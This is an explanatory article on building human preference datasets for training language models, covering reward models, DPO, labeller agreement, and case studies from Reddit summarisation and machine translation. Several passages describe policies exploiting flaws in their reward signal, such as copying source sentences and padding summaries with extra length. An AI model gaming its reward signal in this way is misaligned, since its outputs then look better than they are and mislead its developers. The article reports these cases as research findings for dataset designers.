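# Building Preference Datasets for New Tasks: From Summarisation to Question Answering and Translation

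## How preference data trains a language model

Preference data record which of two or more texts people judged to be better. Developers use them to fine-tune language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An older method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example outputs, usually written by humans. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that imitation treats a made-up fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error, and that it pushes the model towards bad examples as well as good ones. The OpenAI team instead paid people to choose between summaries and trained a model on their choices.

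In a preference comparison, a person called a labeller chooses between candidate outputs for the same input. A preference dataset is a collection of these inputs, outputs and judgments. For a summarisation task, the input might be a Reddit post, such as one reprinted by Stiennon and colleagues in which the writer is going to the beach the next day on a first ever date and wants advice. One model's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl the writer met a few days ago. Another summary leaves out the girl but says that this is a first date, that they will cycle there and that the writer is nervous. The labeller decides which summary would be more useful to someone who cannot see the post.

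*Bridging the Gap*, a survey of human feedback on generated text by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, gives an example of a preference between two answers to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. Answer A starts with people going somewhere, answer B with the moon being a satellite, and the labeller prefers A. *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), gives an example for translation, using a Chinese sentence about a man named Martelly and an electoral body in Haiti. The reference (the human-written translation that comes with the dataset) is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote out "Provisional Electoral Council" in full, and Xu and colleagues consider its version better. Preferences can also be collected without human labellers. For most of their training data, Xu and colleagues chose the preferred translation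 using scores from two quality estimation metrics, which are models that score a translation without seeing a reference.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an earlier OpenAI paper, helps explain why annotators are asked to choose between outputs rather than score them. In early trials, people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. However, a comparison only gives a relative judgement. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that the chosen output only has to be better than the alternatives shown, so all the outputs, including the chosen one, may be wrong.

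### From choices to scores

A reward model turns these choices into a number for any single output. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a supervised model by adding a layer that returns one score, $r(x,y)$, for output $y$ given input $x$. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how likely a person is to prefer one output to another:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

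Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at $z=0$. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the output the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one passed over:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the first summary 1.5 and the second 0.5. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the scores imply a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first. If the labeller does, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, using the natural logarithm. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is 1.31, and training will push the two scores closer together or swap their order. The same loss also handles disagreement between labellers. If 73 of 100 labellers had picked the first summary, a gap of 1 would give almost exactly the lowest average loss; if 60 had, the best gap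 would be about 0.4.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same loss as any other pair with that gap. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the input changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is best under the penalised objective described below. The comparisons alone therefore give no reason to read a score of 2 on one post as better than a score of 1 on another. The formula also extends to more than two candidates. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four at a time, partly because a choice among four makes better use of the effort of reading the input. They divided the exponentiated score of the chosen text by the sum of the exponentiated scores of all four.

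### From scores to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to train the policy, meaning the language model that produces the outputs. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Left to itself this would drift, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, normally the one that SFT produced:

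$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)]$ over the policy's own outputs, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An output that the policy has made twice as probable as it was at the start incurs a penalty of $0.69\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for the term: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. When they weakened the penalty, labellers liked the summaries better at first, then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A reward model is therefore reliable only for outputs near those it was trained on, and how far that range extends is worth measuring for each new task.

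Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised objective is the starting model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. Turned round, this expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log[\pi(y|x)/\pi_0(y|x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the input. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry gap, which leaves a loss on the policy itself:

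$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Ideally, the starting model generates the outputs in each pair. When a public dataset was built from a different model that is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen outputs.

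The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both outputs become less likely. This weakness matters more for some tasks than for others. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-probability of the chosen translation drops by 2 while that of the rejected one drops by 7, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, but the model becomes about seven times less likely to produce the translation people wanted. Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, warn of this failure in translation, where the two candidates often differ by a few words. Xu and colleagues guard against it by adding an ordinary SFT term on the chosen output.

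### What ties a dataset to its task

Nothing in these formulas is specific to summaries. The symbols $x$ and $y$ stand for any text, and whatever makes a dataset suit one task and not another comes in through the way people build it:

- The inputs. Reddit posts, questions and web sentences in ten languages call for different skills, and the model gets no judgments on material outside the collection.
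- The models that supply the candidates. Lambert advises taking them from the model in training or a close relative, since models differ in their habits and the judgments are most useful on outputs the policy will actually produce. Agrawal and colleagues went the other way and drew on several translation systems of unequal quality.
- The question put to labellers. Stiennon and colleagues wanted to know how faithfully a summary conveys a post. The guidelines of *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, include clarity, count needless length as a fault, and tell labellers to take the shorter answer if two are otherwise tied.
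- The labellers. Fernandes and colleagues cite a comparison in which professional translators and crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) ranked the same translation systems in completely different orders.
- The answer format. Labellers may pick one of two, pick one of four, or mark how strongly they prefer one output, with or without the option of a tie. Lambert notes that developers commonly collapse the finer scales to a plain win or loss before training.

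Little is known about how much each data collection choice affects the finished model. In 2023, Fernandes and colleagues found no controlled study of how these choices affect a model's ability to generalise.

### Agreement

Two labellers who see the same candidates often choose differently, so preference datasets are usually checked by measuring how much labellers disagree. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same output. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts. Stiennon and colleagues report 73% agreement among researchers choosing between two summaries.

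The gap between 73% agreement on pairs and 60% on sets of four mostly reflects the number of options. Two people who choose at random agree on half of all pairs but on only a quarter of all sets of four. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* sets out the standard correction, which subtracts chance agreement from observed agreement and divides the result by the maximum possible agreement above chance. This gives (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.46 for pairs and (0.60 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.47 for sets of four, so the two groups of researchers were about equally consistent.

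This correction assumes that a random judge would use every option equally often. Krippendorff's alpha drops the assumption and estimates chance from the answers people really gave:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case with two judges who label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. Fourteen of their twenty labels are 0s, so random matches are common. Expected disagreement is therefore 0.44, and with observed disagreement at 0.40, alpha is 0.095. A preference dataset can have a similar skew if labellers call most pairs a tie. Alpha also works with any number of judges, with missing judgments, and with scales on which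 small disagreements should count less than large ones, all of which are common in data from paid labellers.

Artstein and Poesio mention 0.67 as an accepted threshold for agreement in computational linguistics, and both OpenAI figures fall well below it when corrected for chance. But that threshold developed around tasks such as labelling the function of a sentence, where a right answer plausibly exists. There may be no right answer when choosing between two decent summaries, and Fernandes and colleagues cite work that treats some of the variation as useful information about the people judging. High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Artstein and Poesio observe that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

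### Three meanings of transfer

Near the end of their paper, Stiennon and colleagues write that their methods could work for "any task where humans can compare samples". Their examples are translating text, answering questions, holding a conversation, and producing music or artificial speech.

The narrowest reading, and the one closest to the wording, is that the procedure transfers. Someone can get a better translator by collecting comparisons of translations and training on them. Testing this requires a new dataset for every task, and success doesn't show whether the summary data helped. This is also the expensive reading to test. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeller hours on their training set, and Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000 as a smaller one.

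A stronger claim is that a reward model trained on comparisons from one task can pick out good outputs on another. This can be tested by measuring how often the reward model agrees with labellers on the new task, without further training. Stiennon and colleagues do not claim this, but they come close when they suggest that training one model to predict feedback across many tasks might reduce the data each task needs.

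Policy transfer is the claim that a model trained on preferences for one task also writes better outputs on another. To test it, labellers compare that model's outputs on the new task with those of a model that had no preference training. The same two tests apply to a smaller change, from a source domain (the kind of data on which people gave their preferences) to a target domain (the kind on which the model is then used). Stiennon and colleagues ran both tests when they moved from summarising Reddit posts to summarising news articles, which changed the domain but not the task.

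Either a reward model or the policy trained on it can work well where the other fails. A reward model may order most pairs of news summaries correctly and still produce a poor policy when the policy is trained hard against it, because training favours outputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A policy may keep a useful behaviour, such as covering more of its source text, on a new task where its reward model's scores would be worthless. A developer who used DPO has a policy to try on the next task but no separate reward model.

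## Summaries of Reddit posts: OpenAI's datasets of 2019 and 2020

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human choices for four tasks, two of which concerned style. In these two, the model read a short excerpt from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Labellers picked the most "positive and happy" of four continuations in the first task and the most vividly descriptive in the second. When the model was trained on about 5,000 choices per task, labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for description. Quadrupling the data to 20,000 choices made almost no difference.

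Summarisation needed far more data and worked less well. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices for news articles and another 60,000 for TL;DR (short for "too long; didn't read"), a dataset of Reddit posts whose authors had added their own summaries, which serve as the references. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to the references 96% of the time. This figure worried the researchers, and the outputs showed that the model had learned to copy. It lifted whole sentences from the post 71% of the time, though it usually skipped a greeting at the start. Given a choice between the model's summary and the post's first three sentences, labellers chose the three sentences 55% of the time.

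Copying did keep most of the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 TL;DR summaries from each model, and 26 of the copying model's contained only statements that the post supported. For a model trained with SFT to imitate the Reddit authors, the figure was 8 out of 30. Its errors often came from swapping names or combining two sentences incorrectly.

### How a shortcut becomes the objective

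The instructions told labellers to penalise summaries that included information missing from the post, but had no rule against copying. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying that followed. The first is that the original model sometimes copied, its copied summaries were accurate, labellers rightly chose them, and training reinforced the copying. But this doesn't explain why labellers ranked copied sentences so far above summaries written by people. The second is that copying is very easy to check for. A labeller who mainly looks for sentences lifted from the post can work much faster than one who weighs up each summary.

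A reward model learns only from labellers' choices, not their reasons, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from a considered judgment. Training then exaggerates whatever pattern the choices contain. Suppose labellers choose a copied summary over a paraphrase 80% of the time, or at odds of 4 to 1. The reward model will learn a gap of $\log 4$ between them. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the odds of copying by $4^{1/\beta}$, which is $4^{10}$, or about a million, when $\beta = 0.1$. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but a habit found in four out of five choices can still become one the policy follows almost every time.

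The researchers agreed with one another roughly 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. On TL;DR, they agreed with the labellers only 46% of the time according to the main text of the paper, or 38% according to the appendix, which lists 46% as the rate between two labellers. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.47 among the researchers and either 0.28 or 0.17 between researchers and labellers. On either figure, many labellers were doing a different task from the one the researchers had in mind. Evaluation with the same labellers could not reveal this, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that it only shows how well the model fits those people's judgments.

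Ziegler and colleagues blame the poor quality control partly on collecting data online, while the policy was still training. The system kept at least 1,000 requests open with Scale AI, the labelling company, and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. Scale screened freelancers by mixing in test items on which trusted labellers had agreed. But those items came from the original model, so they became easier to tell apart from the real ones as the policy changed. By the time Scale spotted a careless worker, the reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's choices. They concluded that the next project should collect its data in batches.

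### What the 2020 project changed

Stiennon and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, took that advice. They defined the goal as summaries of under 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. Their procedure became stricter as the project went on, but in outline it worked like this:

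1. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers, talked through the disagreements and drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style.
2. They recruited labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and two labelling companies, and put them through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, the labeller saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Pay was by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons someone finished, which weakened the incentive to take shortcuts.
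3. Before seeing the post, the labeller read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean. The team called these notes "naive interpretations". Someone who already knows the story can fill in a gap in a summary without noticing it, so the notes brought out ambiguities that labellers might otherwise have missed.
4. The labeller then compared the two summaries on a 9-point scale, recording how confident they were that one was better than the other.
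5. Most comparisons went to a single labeller, but 10–20% of each person's work came from a shared pool. The researchers used this pool to calculate agreement rates and to show labellers where they had differed from others. They also answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours, made occasional video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.
6. After each large batch, the team retrained the reward model on all the labels so far and generated new summaries. Most batches included comparisons between a reference and a summary from the SFT model, as a check for drift. If labellers had begun to choose the reference more or less often, their standards would probably have been shifting. The rate stayed roughly constant.

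The training set contained 64,832 comparisons. The team chose which models to sample from as it went along. Going by its list of sources, about 28,000 comparisons included a human-written reference, while fewer than 9,000 were between two samples from the same RLHF policy. About two thirds of the underlying posts came from forums about relationships. The public release is larger because it includes comparisons made for evaluation. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) counted 177,467 usable comparisons in the release, with summaries from 81 sources.

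On a subset of comparisons between summaries from one SFT model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (standard error 4 points). The gap from 2019 had therefore closed, though the difference between the two rates is within the noise, so labellers weren't necessarily more reliable than researchers. Corrected for chance, labeller-researcher agreement was now 0.54.

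### What the comparisons bought

The main result is that labellers preferred summaries from an RLHF policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the reference summaries 61% of the time. This percentage is called the win rate, and it was 43% for an SFT model ten times the size. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy did better than either. When labellers rated overall quality on a 7-point scale, they gave full marks to 45% of that policy's summaries, 20% of those from the SFT model of the same size, and 23% of the references.

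The 61% win rate is not directly comparable with the 96% of 2019, because the labellers had very different standards. The copying had also largely gone. The larger RLHF policy shared 46% of its word pairs with the post, slightly fewer than the 49% of the SFT model it started from. Better labels may not be the only reason. The 2019 policy that copied heavily had started from plain GPT-2, and when Ziegler and colleagues started from an SFT model instead, the trained policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues always started from an SFT model, and their models were also larger. Nobody ran the 2020 training with the 2019 labels, so the effect of the new procedure on the finished summaries is unknown.

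Besides the thousands of labeller hours, the project took a lot of the researchers' own time, and training the larger policy by reinforcement learning took 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days). More labels brought modest gains, with each doubling of the data between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons raising the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. The eightfold increase therefore added a little over 3 points, and if the trend continued, adding another 3 would require about half a million comparisons. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points without any new labels. Neither more labels nor a larger model could bring accuracy to 100%, because accuracy was measured by agreement with a labeller's choice, and labellers often disagree with each other.

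### Why labellers disagree

In the training data, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. For comparisons that several people had judged, Stiennon and colleagues tested whether a majority vote would be more reliable. One labeller matched the researchers 72% of the time. If three labellers each did so independently, the majority would be right whenever all three or any two of them were:

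$$0.72^3 + 3 \times 0.72^2 \times 0.28 \approx 0.81$$

The paper reports 77%, so the second and third votes added only about half of what independence predicts.

One likely reason is that some comparisons are hard for everyone. Suppose 40% of comparisons are toss-ups, on which labellers match the researchers half the time, and labellers match the researchers on 87% of the rest. One labeller would then match them 72% of the time overall, and a majority of three 77%, as in the paper. Extra votes don't help on toss-ups, so in this example even a hundred labellers per comparison couldn't exceed 80%.

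Errors by the researchers could produce almost the same result. If a researcher misjudges a pair, labellers who judge it correctly are all counted as wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer, which researchers find 84% of the time and labellers 82%, and that errors are independent rather than concentrated on hard pairs. Researchers would then agree with each other 73% of the time, labellers would match researchers 72% of the time, and a majority of three labellers would match them 78% of the time. The majority vote result alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

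Other evidence shows that difficulty varies between pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reprints two pairs from the dataset that received 22 votes each. The votes split 11 to 11 on one pair and were unanimous on the other. If labellers were right 82% of the time on every pair, an even split of 22 votes would occur about once in 2,000 pairs. Agreement between researchers also fell from about 80% on the easiest kind of comparison, an SFT sample against a reference, to about 65% on two samples from one RLHF policy. Bakshi and colleagues found that labellers reported less confidence on pairs from the same policy than the estimated difference in quality would predict, but called their overall test of such pairs inconclusive.

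When researchers collect preferences in rounds, the policy's outputs become harder to tell apart as it improves. New labels therefore become less reliable just when the reward model has to learn finer distinctions.

Even in a hard pair, one summary may be better than the other. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, either because discussion brought out details that one of them had missed or because they persuaded each other. Stiennon and colleagues give a hard example, in which a bride whose mother left when she was 14 posts that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. Summary A covers more of the post but wrongly says that she has doubts about trying on dresses. Summary B accurately says that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law, but it misses most of the story. Four labellers chose A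 and three chose B. Their instructions put essence above accuracy but gave no fixed rule for weighing the two, so a careful reader could defend either choice.

Researchers still use the data to test methods for training on unreliable labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) flips 20% to 40% of the labels at random and compares how well different training methods perform. Random flips are equally likely on easy and hard pairs, whereas labellers disagree mostly on hard ones, so a method that does well on this test may still do poorly on ordinary labeller data.

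### Whether to drop weak labels

Stiennon and colleagues found that discarding the least reliable labels did not improve the reward model. They tried setting a confidence threshold for each labeller, above which they expected 80% agreement with the researchers, and dropping the labels below it. They also tried leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others. Low-confidence labels helped less than high-confidence ones, but the model still did better with them than without them. Labels that are right 60% of the time still push the model in the right direction on average, and discarding them shrinks the dataset. The team did use the confidence filter on its validation data, where cleaner labels made it easier to choose between reward models.

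A later re-implementation, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), gives some idea of how uneven the labels are. Its reward model with about a billion parameters matched 77% of the labels in one batch and 51% in another, which is no better than guessing. The 6.9-billion-parameter model also did surprisingly well on labels with a confidence value of 1, matching 80% of them, against 77% at a value of 9. The paper treats 1 as very low confidence and leaves the result unexplained. But Stiennon and colleagues describe a scale on which labellers could express confidence in either summary. If 1 meant certainty about one summary and 9 certainty about the other, both values would mark easy pairs, which would explain the high agreement at 1.

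Gooding and Mansoor studied which comparisons should go into the training set when their number is fixed. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, all judged by more than one person. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels like that of the full dataset, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the highest accuracy, and the low-agreement set gave clearly the lowest.

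Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. Training on data with a range of agreement levels gave the strongest correlations for coherence (0.54) and relevance (the choice of important content, 0.74). Training on high-agreement data gave the strongest correlation for factual consistency (0.75). With low-agreement data, the correlation for coherence was slightly negative. They attribute the pattern to the difference in quality between the two summaries in each pair. People agree readily when one summary is plainly bad, and a model trained only on such pairs may learn superficial signs of quality.

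The two sets of results are compatible. In the 2020 tests, filtering removed labels without replacing them, so the dataset shrank. Gooding and Mansoor kept the size constant, so each disputed comparison took the place of one that might have been more useful for training. Weak labels that have already been paid for are probably worth keeping, but a new batch of pairs sent for labelling should not consist entirely of near-ties. The case against maximising agreement is weaker than the case against minimising it. The random sample was close in make-up to the spread and did nearly as well, and each training set was small.

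Gooding and Mansoor also used their reward models to train a small summariser, and again the spread did best and low agreement did worst. But they evaluated the summaries only with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from SFT models, and about 50%, or chance level, on summaries from their RLHF policy.

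### Length

Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues expected this and kept only references of between 24 and 48 tokens. The RLHF policies learned to write close to the upper limit. To estimate how much this helped them, the team fitted a model that predicts the labeller's choice from which policies wrote the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. With the lengths set equal, the policies' win rates against the references fell by about 5 percentage points, to around 65% for the larger policy. At that size, length accounted for about a third of RLHF's advantage over SFT.

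The reward model favoured longer summaries more than the labellers did. The team asked labellers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then compared the reward model's scores with the choices of other people who didn't know which version had been edited. When the edit made the summary longer, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 89% of the time, as often as people chose it. When the edit made the summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time, or 63% according to the main text. Training a policy against these scores would therefore somewhat encourage padding.

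Another test exposed a bias in the reward models. The researchers took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end, which made them worse because people don't post there for advice. The smaller reward model still scored the longer version higher about two thirds of the time, and the larger one about a quarter of the time. The bias probably came from the choice of posts, since most of the dataset was about relationship problems, where a closing request for advice usually belongs in the summary.

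### The missing demonstrations

The 61% against 43% result doesn't show how much of the gain came from using comparisons. The SFT models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written quickly for their own posts. The RLHF policies started from the same imitation training, then also drew on thousands of hours of careful paid work. A fair test would have labellers spend the same hours writing good summaries, then train an SFT model on those. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a test would have been prohibitively expensive.

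Timings from a later project by another OpenAI team suggest how large that baseline would have to be. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had labellers write and compare summaries of book passages. Writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes and comparing two took about 2.3, with the reading time spread across the tasks. At that ratio, labellers could have written about 23,000 summaries in the time needed for 64,832 comparisons. The filtered Reddit data had over 120,000 summaries, so the baseline would have used fewer but much better examples.

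The book project also comes closest to the missing experiment, because its demonstrations came from paid labellers instead of Reddit users. Wu and colleagues found that, on book passages, reinforcement learning from comparisons improved faster than imitation as the amount of data grew. The advantage was clearer when they measured the data by human time instead of the number of labels. This supports the 2020 result, although the texts were different and the reinforcement learning again started from a model trained on demonstrations.

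Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, used the Reddit data to study how to divide a fixed number of training examples between demonstrations and comparisons. They used DPO on models of up to about 8 billion parameters. With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, the best mix was mostly comparisons. On summaries, training on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, worked about as well as training on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations.

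These experiments assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. From published prices for human work, Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that a demonstration costs between one and two times as much, which would strengthen the case for comparisons. But their demonstrations were again the Reddit posters' own summaries, so the weak results for imitation may still reflect weak examples. They also used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as the judge. This has become common with the TL;DR data; *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for instance, uses GPT-4 to judge whether a new policy's summaries beat the references. This is much cheaper than the 2020 procedure, but the win rates then depend on how the model judges summaries, and they can't be compared directly with the 61% that came from trained labellers.

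## Translations rated by customers and students

The OpenAI teams collected comparisons because people had struggled to give consistent scores. In 2018, researchers at Heidelberg University in Germany tested whether this was true of translations and came to doubt it. They ran the test after a trial on the shopping site eBay in which customers' ratings of single translations were useless for training.

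### Star ratings on eBay

eBay translates product titles automatically. Customers of its Spanish site who moved the mouse over a translated title saw the English original and five stars, with an invitation to rate the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, worked with about 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles. Customers had no instructions on what the stars meant, and half of the titles had a full five.

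To check the ratings, three bilingual experts followed written guidelines and rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). For example, customers gave one star to the translated title of a packet of bean seeds, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66. But the experts barely agreed with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure like Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.12. Most product titles are strings of keywords, which even people with guidelines found hard to rate on a five-point scale.

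The team measured progress with BLEU, which counts how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference translation. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a good translation can score low if it is worded differently from the reference. The starting model, trained on general text, scored 28.4 on product titles. Training it with the stars as rewards lowered its score to 28.2. Shuffling the stars at random among the translations gave the same score, so the model had learned nothing from the stars.

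Training the model to imitate translations of product titles improved it, but selecting those translations by customer rating made little difference. A model trained on only the five-star translations scored 34.4, compared with 34.2 for a random selection of the same size and 34.5 for the full set.

Search behaviour was more useful. When a customer types a Spanish query, eBay translates it into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish. The researchers assumed that a good translation of a title the customer clicked on would contain the customer's own words. If someone searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), the reward favoured a title with "candado" over one with "cerradura", another word for a lock. Training on 164,065 clicked titles with this reward raised the share of query words found in the titles to 68%, compared with 63% for a model trained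 on the same titles without it. The reward mainly improved this word overlap, since BLEU rose only from 34.4 to 34.5.

The researchers attributed the star ratings' failure to unreliability because the same training methods had worked in simulations that used BLEU scores instead of customer ratings. They also suspected that some customers were rating the photo, the product or the whole purchase rather than the translation. This is a separate problem from unreliability, because a customer who always gives five stars to a good bargain is rating consistently.

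### The Heidelberg experiment

The follow-up study removed these distractions. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) translated German sentences from TED talks into English with two models, one general and one adapted to such talks. They selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed greatly in overlap with the reference translation.

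Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Fourteen students compared the translations in pairs, choosing the better one or "no preference". All were fluent in both languages, and their instructions were two sentences long. To test whether each student's judgments were consistent, the researchers showed 200 of the translations, or 100 of the pairs, a second time.

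| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between students, raw | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between students, standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Between students, after dropping inconsistent students | 0.51 (8 of 16 left) | 0.39 (5 of 14 left) |
| Between students, after dropping disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Within students, on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Students agreed with each other equally poorly whether they rated translations or chose between two. They were more consistent with their own earlier judgments when choosing, but with so few students, a difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). They also found choosing slightly easier, giving it 5.7 compared with 4.8 for rating, on a scale where 10 meant very easy.

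Standardising corrects for the way each person uses the scale. Suppose a lenient student rates three translations 5, 4 and 3, and a strict student rates them 3, 2 and 1. They agree on the order but not on any of the ratings. Subtracting each student's average (4 and 2) and dividing by that student's standard deviation (0.82 for both) turns both sets of ratings into 1.2, 0 and −1.2. A third student who gave 5, 3 and 1 would get the same values.

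Pairwise choices can't be standardised, because a choice has no average level to subtract. Kreutzer and colleagues count this against comparisons, since each student's habits stay in the data. But standardising mostly corrects for leniency, which doesn't affect comparisons. All three students in the example would choose the first translation over the second. Other habits, such as caring more about grammar than about a missing word, affect both ratings and comparisons. Standardised ratings agreed significantly better than raw ones, but neither differed significantly from pairwise choices in agreement.

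The correction also needs many ratings from each person, and the translations should be of similar quality from one person to the next. If a customer rates only one title, there is no spread to divide by, and a student who happened to get the worst translations would look strict.

### What the filters did

The widest gap in favour of ratings, 0.51 against 0.39, appeared only after the researchers dropped students who often contradicted themselves. They tried a range of cut-offs and chose a different one for each format, an alpha of 0.49 for ratings and 0.66 for pairwise choices. One group had five students left, so a single person could noticeably change the result. When the researchers kept all the students and dropped the most disputed items instead, pairwise choices came out slightly ahead.

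The five remaining students had an average alpha of 0.73 when their ratings were compared with their own repeat ratings, but only 0.39 when compared with each other's. Their preferences were therefore stable but different, and stricter screening for consistency would not have made them agree.

Filtering can greatly raise agreement without making people's judgments more reliable. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA's team kept the three most similar judgments on each pair of answers and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.84 on another chance-corrected scale. The filtered data may well be better for training, but the higher figure is weak evidence of how reliably people judge.

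The Heidelberg students' split votes suggest that many disagreements were over pairs in which neither translation was clearly better. Everyone preferred "multicellular communities" to "multi-tent communities", but they split almost evenly over two translations of a sentence about composers. Both translations wrote "bach" without a capital and turned the name of the conductor Esa-Pekka Salonen into "salons".

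### Two reward models

The next question was which format made the better training data. Kreutzer and colleagues standardised the ratings, averaged them across students and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They then trained a reward model to predict this average by regression, minimising the mean squared error:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_i - \hat r_i\big)^2$$

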